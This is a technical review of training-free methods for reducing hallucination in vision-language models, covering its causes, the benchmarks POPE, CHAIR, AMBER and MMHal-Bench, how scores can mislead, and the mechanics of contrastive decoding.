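# Training-free methods for reducing hallucination in vision-language models, and their limits

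## What hallucination is and what counts as training-free

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical scans. Their output sometimes contains statements that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. For example, a model may mention a chair beside a table when the image shows no chair, or count seven people when there are six.

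One remedy for hallucination is to train the model further on examples of good and bad answers. That takes data, computing power and access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so much research has gone into methods that avoid further training. Some of these "training-free" methods change how the model picks its words or alter its internal calculations while it runs. Others run the image through the model again, check its answer with other software, or withhold the answer.

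### From image to words

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The projector converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the form the language model uses to represent text tokens (words or parts of words). The language model receives the visual tokens and the prompt's text tokens in one sequence. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 used in much of the research on hallucination, has 576, according to *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025). The image therefore takes up most of the input. *AdaptVision*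 (2025) puts the number of visual tokens at up to 20 times the number of text tokens.

The language model processes the sequence in layers. After each layer every position holds a vector, its hidden state. Attention is the mechanism by which one position draws on others: the model computes a set of weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the other positions in those proportions. From the last hidden state the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities. It picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. For an image *v*, a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

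p(y | v, x) = p(y₁ | v, x) × p(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | v, x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is conditioned on the answer's earlier words as well as the image, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for predicting later words.

Suppose a photograph shows a table with a lamp beside it and no chair, and the caption so far reads "Beside the table stands a". For simplicity, assume there are only three candidates for the next token, with logits of 2 for "chair", 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "cat". Raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "chair". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "lamp" about one time in four. Adding 1.5 to the logit of "lamp" would raise its probability to 0.59, and greedy decoding would then get the caption right. Many training-free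 methods are ways of finding such a correction without knowing in advance that the lamp is there.

### Kinds of hallucination

A common scheme, used in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), divides hallucinations into three types. Object hallucinations name things that are absent. Attribute hallucinations give a visible thing the wrong colour, size, material or number. Relation hallucinations misstate how things are connected, such as placing a cup on a table when it stands next to it. The boundaries vary between schemes, and *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) puts errors of spatial position under attributes rather than relations. Wrong counts should be a separate type, since a model can recognise every object in an image and still miscount them. Most of the evidence concerns only objects, because the two most common tests, POPE (yes/no questions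 about whether an object is in the image) and CHAIR (a count of absent objects in captions), check nothing else.

Researchers also disagree about which object errors count as hallucinations. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, include objects that the model overlooks, which others treat as omissions. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, exclude misrecognised objects. When Google's Gemini mistook a lamp on a wall for a second gun, they recorded a recognition error, not a hallucination. The second gun is a hallucination under the broader definition, which covers statements that the image does not support.

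Murlidaran and Eckstein found very few errors of either kind in recent commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3. But they tested only 200 images, asked for a single sentence about each, and told the models to leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene. The models could therefore omit uncertain details, which left few opportunities for hallucination. Research on the causes of hallucination shows that questions naming an absent object are much harder for models.

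### Proposed causes

Researchers still disagree about why VLMs hallucinate, and the choice of remedy depends on the cause. Strengthening the influence of the image helps only if the visual tokens carry the right information and the language model underuses it.

The simplest explanation for hallucination is that the encoder fails to pick up what the picture shows. Xu and colleagues tested this by interfering with the encoder of LLaVA-1.5. Noise, lower resolution or a weaker encoder cut average accuracy on POPE from 0.842 to between 0.739 and 0.822, while a stronger encoder raised it to 0.864. The stronger encoder, which removed about one error in seven, is the more informative test, because a degraded image would be expected to lead to worse answers anyway.

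A rival explanation is that hallucination comes from language priors, the expectations about text that the language model learned in training and applies regardless of the image. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder alone on POPE questions that the full model had answered wrongly. The encoder is from CLIP, which also has a text encoder, so they could measure how closely each image matched the phrase "A photo of a [object]". This method gave the right answer on 83% of the questions, and they concluded that the encoder can detect the objects and that the language model is mainly responsible for the errors.

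The figure is weaker than it looks. Ren and colleagues also report a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%, and it follows from the three numbers that about 82% of the questions had the same correct answer. A program that always gave that answer, without seeing the image, would have scored almost as well. If precision and recall refer to "yes" answers, as is usual with POPE, then most of these questions were about objects that were present but that LLaVA-1.5 had missed. When the object was absent, the encoder would have been wrong about six times in seven.

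Their second experiment is better evidence. They compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence averaged 1.20 when the model answered correctly and 0.46 when it hallucinated, so the image changed the output less when the model hallucinated. For a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, LLaVA-1.5 produced "seven" with or without the image. But an image that the encoder reads badly would also change the output little, so the measurement cannot fully separate the two explanations.

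Frequent co-occurrence is a more specific kind of prior. Tables usually come with chairs, and a model that has learnt this may report a chair on the strength of the table. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark, HalluScope, to isolate the effect. For each image they asked about an object that was present, an unrelated absent object, and an absent object that their statistics ranked as the likeliest companion of what was there. For a baseball scene these were a bat, a statue and a baseball cap. A fourth question took the absent object for granted, by asking what logo the cap bore, and a language model judged whether the answer rejected the premise. The percentages of correct answers on 3,000 images, for three open models, were:

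| Model | Object present | Unrelated absent object | Likely but absent object | Question that presupposes the absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |

Khayatan and colleagues take the high scores in the first two columns as a sign that vision is adequate and that priors cause the remaining errors. The claim about priors seems too strong for the third column, since telling a cap from a helmet is a harder visual task than noticing that there is no statue. The fourth column supports the claim better, because accuracy falls by a further 17 to 48 points when the question is reworded but the image and the absent object stay the same.

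The last explanation concerns long answers. Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, and a common explanation is that the model relies less on the image as its own text gets longer. Zheng, Qian and colleagues, in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, confirmed the pattern on 500 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. But when they cropped the images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details, the hallucinations came earlier, which length alone cannot explain. They suggest that once the model has described everything it recognised, it adds other plausible things to make the description sound complete.

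The evidence is mixed on whether hallucinating models give too little attention to the image, which is the assumption behind many remedies. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the share of attention that falls on the image predicts which objects are hallucinated, using a score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 45 for LLaVA-1.5, 57 for Qwen-VL and 64 for MiniGPT-4 (two other open models), while an object's position in the answer alone scored about 71 on all three. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) pushed the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL towards greater reliance on the image. This sometimes increased hallucination, and the direction that helped one model could harm the other. A method that always increases reliance on the image is therefore likely to fail on some models.

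### What "training-free" covers

Training-based methods update the model's weights, often using pairs of answers, one faithful to the image and one hallucinated. Wu and colleagues note that these methods need large datasets and a lot of computing, and sometimes make the model worse at general tasks. When Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 20,000 such pairs, the share of false presuppositions it rejected rose from 6% to 85%, but its accuracy on objects that were present fell from 95% to 84%.

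Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which give the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. A method is training-free if it needs no gradient updates to the model's weights. Training-free methods still differ greatly in how much example data, extra computation or help from other trained models they need. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works on text and vision models, Huang (2026) sorts methods into four levels by how much preparation they need. Methods at the first level use existing parts as they are. Those at the second estimate a threshold or a direction from calibration examples, those at the third fit an auxiliary model, and those at the fourth update the main model itself. Huang counts only the first two levels as the core of the field, with 32 methods in the first and 12 in the second.

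Methods that change only decoding come closest to needing nothing extra. They rescore the candidate tokens, for instance by comparing two runs of the same model, and change nothing before the logits. But they often have settings that someone must choose. Huang classes DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, as a calibrated method because its developers used validation data to choose the range of layers.

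Calibration can involve much more than choosing a setting or two. Wu and colleagues call their method training-free, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. To prepare it, they collect two small sets of examples in which the image contradicts common sense or the accompanying text, then fit a regression at each layer to find the direction in the hidden states associated with relying on the image. For long answers, they also use a separate calibration set to estimate how the hallucination rate changes with position in the answer. Huang remarks that obtaining steering vectors through such regressions involves fitting a predictive model, even if only its coefficients are used afterwards.

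Other methods keep the VLM frozen but depend on a trained detector, so any gain may come from the detector. Wu and colleagues mention one that trains a small classifier for each attention head (one of the parallel attention units within a layer), and several pipelines use separate vision models to check a caption.

Optimising the input is a less obvious case, because it uses gradients to change the image's pixels rather than the model's weights. Xu and colleagues used this technique to cause hallucination. They adjusted images step by step, keeping the changes small, until the model's correct answers became hallucinated ones, and then used the altered images as training data. A method that ran the same kind of search for better answers would meet the definition of training-free, but it would need many passes through the model for every image.

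Weight editing is a borderline case of a training-free method. A method can compute a change to a weight matrix once, using linear algebra on a set of examples, and write it into the model. This counts as training-free because it uses no gradients, but the model no longer has the weights its developers released.

### What access each method needs

| What the method changes | Access it needs | Use on a closed commercial model |
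|---|---|---|
| The prompt, the crop of the image, or the finished answer | Text and images in, text out | Yes |
| The scores of candidate tokens | Logits or probabilities at every step, and control over the next token | Only if the provider offers both |
| Attention or hidden states | The model's internals while it runs | No |
| The image, by gradients | The weights, to compute gradients | No |
| A weight matrix | The weights, with permission to alter them | No |

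The requirement in the second row is stricter than it may appear. Some methods need only a measure of the model's confidence, and the probabilities of the few most likely tokens may be enough for that. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts one set of logits from another, needs scores for all the plausible candidates from two runs that share the same generated text so far. It must also choose each token before the model continues, which is impossible through an interface that returns a finished answer with some token probabilities.

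With only a model's text output, one can still revise a draft in a second pass, sample repeatedly to see whether the answers agree, or use a separate detector to look for the objects that an answer names. Murlidaran and Eckstein had only text output when they classified the errors of commercial models. They asked follow-up questions, such as whether there was an object in a certain person's hands, and inferred from the replies what had gone wrong.

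Methods that alter hidden states can only be tested on open models, and many studies choose old ones so that they can compare their results with earlier work. Wu and colleagues tested their method on LLaVA-1.5, Shikra, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP, all released in 2023. On the hardest questions in HalluScope, LLaVA-1.5 scored 6% while Qwen2.5-VL scored 65%, so a method that helps the older model may have little left to correct on a newer one.

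## How hallucination is measured, and how a score can mislead

Most claims that a method reduces hallucination are based on POPE's yes/no questions or CHAIR's count of objects that captions mention but the images don't contain. A model can raise its POPE score by answering "no" more often, or improve its CHAIR score by writing shorter captions, without getting any better at recognizing what is in the image.

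### POPE

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) from 500 COCO photographs in which annotators had marked 80 kinds of object. For each photograph they wrote six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The test has three versions, called splits, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random split uses any objects missing from the image. The popular split uses the missing objects that are most common in the collection, and the adversarial split uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. For a photograph of a bare dining table, the three splits might use a giraffe, a person and a chair, respectively.

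Each of the three splits has 3,000 questions, and the right answer to half of them is "yes". Those 1,500 questions, which are about objects present in the image, are the same in every split, so the splits differ only in their questions about absent objects. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version with 27,000 questions, which adds images from two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA.

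Answers fall into four groups. A "yes" about a present object is a true positive (TP), and a "yes" about an absent object is a false positive (FP), which is the hallucination. A "no" about an absent object is a true negative (TN), and a "no" about a present object is a false negative (FN), or miss. If each abbreviation stands for a share of all the questions, the usual measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
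|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | TP + TN | Share of questions answered correctly |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of "yes" answers that are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of present objects that the model confirms |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | A mean of precision and recall that stays low if either is low |
| Yes-ratio | TP + FP | Share of questions answered "yes" |

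Li and colleagues made F1 their main measure, and F1 favours models that say "yes". A model that always says "yes" and one that always says "no" both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first has an F1 of 66.7% and the second an F1 of zero. MultiModal-GPT, an early open model, did answer "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial splits.

LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" weakens one of the arguments for POPE, which is that its scores are more stable than CHAIR's. Li and colleagues tested the original LLaVA with four wordings of the POPE question and four captioning prompts. The standard deviation was 0.78 points for its POPE F1 and 3.22 points for its CHAIR score. But LLaVA said "yes" to more than 95% of the questions in the standard wording, and a model that agrees with nearly everything will have an F1 of about 66.7 however the question is worded. LLaVA's four F1 scores lay between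 66.7 and 68.7. Li and colleagues' comparison of POPE answers with captions is better evidence for the test. InstructBLIP confirmed all 664 of the objects it had named in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 confirmed 961 of 1,034.

### Recovering the errors from the score

Higher accuracy on POPE does not necessarily mean fewer hallucinations, because accuracy also counts misses. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) equates the two. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) ran 17 open models on POPE, including two sizes of InternVL2.5 that had almost the same accuracy, 89.5% and 89.4%. The smaller model answered "yes" for 14% of the absent objects and the larger for only 4%. Their accuracy was similar because the larger model missed 17% of the present objects, against 7% for the smaller. By F1, the smaller model ranked first of the 17 and the larger twelfth,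 even though the smaller hallucinated over three times as often.

A paper that gives accuracy and yes-ratio contains enough information to separate the two kinds of error, because half of POPE's questions concern present objects. That fixes TP + FN at 0.5 and FP + TN at 0.5. Substituting 0.5 − FP for TN in the formula for accuracy gives

accuracy = TP + 0.5 − FP, so TP − FP = accuracy − 0.5.

The yes-ratio gives the sum of the same two quantities, TP + FP. Adding the two equations and halving the result gives the true positives, and subtracting them gives the false positives:

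TP = (yes-ratio + accuracy − 0.5) / 2

FP = (yes-ratio − accuracy + 0.5) / 2

InstructBLIP's results on the adversarial split provide a check. Its accuracy was 74.37% and its yes-ratio 68.97%, which gives a TP of 0.467 and an FP of 0.223. Present and absent objects each account for half of the questions, so doubling these figures shows that InstructBLIP answered "yes" to 93% of the questions about present objects, which matches the recall that Li and colleagues report, and to 45% of those about absent ones.

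Some papers report only accuracy and F1. On a balanced test, recall can then be calculated as F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1). Rounding matters more here, because when both scores are near 90%, an error of 0.1 points in F1 shifts the calculated recall by about one point. If the test is unbalanced and a share *s* of its questions are about objects that are present, 1 − *s* replaces 0.5 in the formulas for TP and FP.

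### Gaining accuracy by saying "no"

An invented example shows how a score can rise without any new information from the image. A model answers 1,000 questions, 500 about present objects and 500 about absent ones. It says "yes" whenever the logit of "yes" is higher than the logit of "no", and the difference between the two is its margin. The questions are distributed as follows:

| Margin of "yes" over "no" | Object present | Object absent |
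|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 20 | 320 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 30 | 70 |
| Above 1 | 450 | 110 |

The model answers "yes" to the 660 questions in the lower two rows, and 180 of those answers are hallucinations. Subtracting 1 from the logit of "yes" on every question, regardless of the image, changes the 100 answers in the middle row from "yes" to "no". This makes 70 wrong answers correct and 30 correct answers wrong.

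| | Original model | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| F1 | 83% | 85% |
| Precision | 73% | 80% |
| Recall | 96% | 90% |
| Yes-ratio | 66% | 56% |

Accuracy rises by four points and F1 also rises, which would make the method look successful, but the model is no better at telling present objects from absent ones. The order of the 1,000 questions by margin has not changed, and only the threshold for saying "yes" has moved. Hallucinations have still fallen from 180 to 110, which a user who minds false reports more than omissions might welcome. Moving the threshold this way raises accuracy whenever the range it crosses contains more absent than present objects, which is likely for a model that says "yes" too often. For a model that says "no" too often, moving it the other way would also raise accuracy.

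A fair test of a method therefore compares it with the same model with its threshold adjusted on separate questions. Researchers have run a version of this control on real models by adding a constant instead of using a contrastive method, as a later section describes.

The recovered errors are useful even when no one has run such a control. Moving the threshold cannot raise true positives while lowering false positives, so if a method does this, a constant shift cannot be the whole explanation. If true and false positives both fall, a shift may explain the entire improvement.

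Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, report ambiguous results, although their method involves training. They further trained a version of LLaVA on people's judgements of which of two answers contained less hallucination. Its accuracy on the adversarial split rose from 80.2% to 80.7%, while its yes-ratio fell from 49.6% to 44.0%. Applying the formulas to these figures shows that the model said "yes" to 13% of absent objects instead of 19%, but also confirmed only 75% of present objects instead of 80%. Without the margins on individual questions, it is impossible to say whether a different threshold would have done as well.

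### Errors in POPE's labels

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 images and agree on whether each object was visible, absent or ambiguous because it depended on how the object was defined. Among the questions that POPE marks "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among those marked "no", 1.7% had the wrong answer and 4.3% were ambiguous. Averaged over the two halves of the test, about 5.5% of labels were wrong and 9% were ambiguous.

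Most of the false "yes" labels came from similar or related objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or a kite carried over the shoulder and labelled as an umbrella. The false "no" labels mostly came from things that are hard to see, such as people behind glass. The original annotators were also inconsistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, which is a question of definition. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and called the result RePOPE.

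The new labels changed the ranking of the 17 models considerably. For six of them, with scores averaged over the three splits, it changed as follows:

| Model | Yes-ratio on POPE | F1 rank on POPE | F1 rank on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 2 | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 4 | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
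| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

The models that fell in the ranking were those that answered "yes" most often. The original labels marked some absent objects as present, so these models gained points for confirming them, while more cautious models lost points for rejecting them. The original ranking was also fragile, since only 1.4 points of F1 separated first place from twelfth.

Label errors matter less when comparing the same model with and without a method, because both runs are scored against the same wrong labels. But the errors don't cancel completely. With so many false "yes" labels, POPE understates the benefit of saying "no" more often, by an amount that depends on how far a method moves the yes-ratio. RePOPE keeps 2,774, 2,727 and 2,684 questions in its three splits and is no longer balanced between "yes" and "no" answers, so calculating a model's errors from RePOPE scores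 requires the general form of the formulas.

As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their remaining apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method that settles easier questions from a single view of the image, and reports 234 apparent errors among those answers on POPE. RePOPE reverses the label in 137 of these cases and drops 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 real errors. Correcting the labels does not make the test harder, however. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models get more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects right, and recommend adding tests with more difficult absent objects.

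### CHAIR

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) applies to free descriptions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions of it, one per object and one per sentence:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences that mention an absent object / all sentences

In current work the second version usually counts whole captions rather than sentences. Lower is better for both.

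To compute them, a program picks out the nouns in a caption, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to match the words to COCO's 80 object categories. "Player", for example, becomes "person", and a special rule prevents "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it in the image or if it appears in one of the image's human-written captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone made too many correct words look like hallucinations. People call a coffee table a table, for instance, but COCO's category covers only dining tables.

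In one of their examples, a captioning model described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, but the photograph has no bench, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and CHAIRₛ for this one caption is 1. A second model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored 0 on both.

The second caption is correct, but it would still have scored 0 if the photograph had contained twenty other objects, because CHAIR ignores omissions. Rohrbach and colleagues defended this, arguing that a caption is a summary and that people tend to prefer correct captions to specific ones. This defence is weaker when someone has asked the model for a detailed description. Some studies, including *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), therefore also report recall, the share of the annotated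 objects that the caption mentions. CHAIR also misses any invented object outside the 80 categories, such as a cloud or a lamp.

### Shorter captions, better scores

In 2018 captions averaged about nine words, and Rohrbach and colleagues found no clear link between caption length and hallucination rate. Descriptions are now far longer. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks the model to describe the image in detail and allows up to 512 tokens.

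Length affects the two versions of CHAIR differently. Suppose that each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being absent, independently of the others. A caption that mentions *n* objects contains at least one hallucination with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for twelve objects and 26% for six. Halving the length would cut CHAIRₛ by 20 points but leave CHAIRᵢ at 5%, because each object is as likely to be wrong as before.

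In practice CHAIRᵢ falls too, because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, as Zheng and colleagues confirmed. Suppose an image has twelve annotated objects, and a caption names ten different objects, of which the seventh and ninth are absent from the image. CHAIRᵢ is 20%. If the model stops after the sixth object, both CHAIR scores drop to zero, and only recall gets worse, falling from 8/12 to 6/12. A method that makes the model end its answer early can therefore appear to correct hallucinations when it has only shortened the answer.

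Li and colleagues found that small changes in the prompt made large differences to CHAIR scores. When they asked mPLUG-Owl, another early model, for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the average length of its captions rose from 36 to 99 words and its CHAIRₛ from 25% to 77%. The wording changed along with the length, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, tested length more cleanly by cutting off the same responses at different points. As the text got longer, more of the responses contained a hallucination, but they also covered more of the objects in the image. A fair comparison of two methods therefore needs captions of similar length, or at least length and recall reported alongside CHAIR.

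### AMBER and MMHal-Bench

Wang and colleagues built AMBER to detect a wider range of errors without paying for a language model as judge. They collected 1,004 images and had people annotate 337 kinds of object, including backgrounds such as floors, along with attributes and contact between objects. The model being tested describes each image, and a program matches the nouns in the description to the annotations, much as in CHAIR. The program makes some mistakes. For example, it may take the colour "orange" for a fruit. A second part of the benchmark has 14,216 yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations.

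AMBER reports coverage, the share of annotated objects that a description mentions, which CHAIR alone does not measure. OpenAI's GPT-4V hallucinated in 31% of its descriptions and Qwen-VL in 24%. But GPT-4V covered 67% of the objects, against Qwen-VL's 49%, and a slightly smaller share of the objects it named were absent from the image (4.6% against 5.5%). The ranking of the two models therefore depends on whether one counts hallucinated objects or the descriptions that contain them. AMBER's overall score, the average of F1 on the yes/no questions and 1 minus CHAIR, does not include coverage.

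AMBER's yes/no questions about whether an object exists all have the answer "no", so a model that always says "no" gets them all right. Wang and colleagues also compute precision and recall for the "no" answers, so an F1 score from AMBER is not comparable with one from POPE.

Sun and colleagues introduced MMHal-Bench alongside their training method. It uses open questions because they had found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes contradict its detailed descriptions. The benchmark has 96 questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and questions that wrongly assume an object is present. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 without seeing the image, using the question, the model's answer, a list of the objects in the image and an answer written by a person. In a check on two models, its judgments of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched people's in 94% of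 cases.

Answers without hallucination get 3 or more, and within each half of the scale, more informative answers score higher. An uninformative answer with no false claim gets 3, while a very informative one with a single mistake gets 2. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well. The average score can also rise without hallucination falling. Their training on human judgements raised the smaller model's score from 1.76 to 2.05, but the share of its answers with a hallucination went from 67% to 68%.

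MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so a hallucination rate of around 60% has a margin of error of about ±10 points, and small gains could be due to chance. The choice of questions also distorts comparisons between models. Sun and colleagues kept questions on which the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated, and that model scored 1.11, below the 1.55 of the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model probably did worse because the questions were selected for its mistakes.

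## How contrastive decoding works

If a language prior makes a model report a chair beside a table, it will probably do so even when the image is barely recognisable. Contrastive decoding exploits this by running the model at each step on both the true input and a distorted one, then lowering the scores of words that the distorted input favours.

Contrastive decoding comes from work on text-only language models. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running a weak "amateur" model beside the main one and suppressing tokens that only the amateur prefers. With images, the amateur is the same VLM given a degraded input, so the method needs no second model.

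### One decoding step

Let z(y) be the logit of a candidate token *y* given the true image, the prompt and the answer so far, and let z′(y) be its logit in the distorted run. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, combined the two as

(1 + α) z(y) − α z′(y)

The number α sets the strength of the contrast, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The expression equals z(y) + α [z(y) − z′(y)], so a token's score rises if its logit is higher with the true input than with the distorted one, and falls if it is lower. Some papers use log-probabilities instead of logits. The result is the same because within each run the two differ by a constant, which drops out when the scores become probabilities.

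Subtraction alone can promote absurd words. A token with a very low score in the true run gets a large boost if its score in the distorted run is lower still. The plausibility constraint prevents this by keeping only the tokens for which

p(y) ≥ β × the probability of the most probable token

where both probabilities come from the true input. All other tokens get a probability of zero. Leng and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.1. The model then picks one of the remaining tokens, greedily or by sampling, appends it to both runs and moves on to the next step.

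This example again uses the photograph of the table and lamp, with the caption at "Beside the table stands a", but the logit of "cat" is now −1. The data table shows two distorted runs, with α = 1.

| Token | Logit, true image | Probability | Case 1: distorted | Case 1: combined | Case 2: distorted | Case 2: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 2 | 0.71 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| lamp | 1 | 0.26 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
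| cat | −1 | 0.04 | −4.5 | 2.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the first case, "chair" comes from the model's learned association with tables. Distorting the image makes "chair" more likely and "lamp" less likely, so after the subtraction "lamp" scores 2 and "chair" scores 1.5. "Cat" has the highest combined score, but the constraint removes it because its original probability of 0.04 is below the threshold of 0.07. Greedy decoding therefore picks "lamp", though sampling would still pick "chair" 38% of the time.

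In the second case the model has misread something in the picture, perhaps a plant stand that looks like a stool. The distortion hides the plant stand, and the logit of "chair" falls to 1. The formula rests on the assumption that such a fall means the image supports the word, so it raises the probability of "chair" from 0.71 to 0.82.

The difference between the cases follows from the formula. If "chair" leads "lamp" by *g* in the true run and by *g′* in the distorted run, its combined lead is (1 + α)g − αg′. "Lamp" overtakes it only if

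g′ > g (1 + α) / α

With α = 1, contrastive decoding overturns the lead only if distorting the input more than doubles it. The lead rose from 1 to 2.5 in the first case and fell from 1 to 0.5 in the second. The constraint also removes "lamp" as a candidate if *g* exceeds ln(1/β), or 2.3 when β is 0.1, so no value of α can overturn a larger lead. On a yes/no question, any answer the model gives a probability above about 91% therefore stands. Contrastive decoding can correct errors that come from priors when the model is unsure, but it cannot be expected to correct a confident mistake or a misread image.

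### Noise in the image

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2023, distorts the image by adding random noise in many small steps. For POPE it uses 999 steps, which should leave something close to pure noise. To show that noise strengthens priors, Leng and colleagues gave a model a picture of a black banana. As the noise increased, "black" became less probable and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". Noise also made models hallucinate more of the objects that often appear with a dining table.

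The main results compare VCD with direct sampling, which draws from the whole vocabulary. On the random split of POPE, with COCO images, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 83.3% to 87.7%, averaged over five runs. The gains on the adversarial split were smaller for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, and the reported accuracy and recall show which errors changed (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
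|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.0 → 80.9 | 73 → 83 | 15 → 22 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.3 → 84.3 | 73 → 82 | 8 → 14 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.8 → 79.6 | 79 → 79 | 27 → 20 |

Two of the three models hallucinated more with VCD, although the method is meant to reduce object hallucination. Their accuracy rose because they missed fewer of the objects that were there. Only InstructBLIP improved by hallucinating less.

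The paper's supplement compares greedy decoding with and without VCD for LLaVA-1.5 on the random split. Greedy decoding reached 87.1% alone and 88.5% with VCD, so the gain shrank from 4.4 points to 1.4. The share of absent objects that the model confirmed as present rose from 2% to 8%.

Leng and colleagues also varied α and β on MME, a benchmark whose hallucination questions cover existence, number, position and colour. Raising α from 0.25 to 1 hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's total score (584 to 592), but raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased it to 635. When β is 0.5, the model can sample only tokens at least half as probable as the top one. This brings sampling close to greedy decoding, which Bendre and colleagues later found accounts for most of the improvement in captioning.

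### Misleading instructions and leftover patches

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image intact and distorts the prompt by putting a role in front of the question, such as "You are a confused object detector". Wang, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024). They designed it around InstructBLIP, in which a module between the encoder and the language model selects image features according to the instruction. A misleading instruction therefore changes the visual input as well as the text. Prefixes meant to make the model more confident also increased hallucination, though less than negative ones like the example above.

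ICD scores each token as z(y) − λ z′(y), without the factor of 1 + α. Dividing the VCD formula by 1 + α gives the ICD formula with λ = α / (1 + α), so with the same distorted run both methods rank the tokens identically and greedy decoding picks the same one. The sampling probabilities differ because VCD's factor widens the gaps between scores. With α = 1, VCD would double the gaps between the original logits even if the distorted run gave every token the same logit, so sampling would pick the top token more often.

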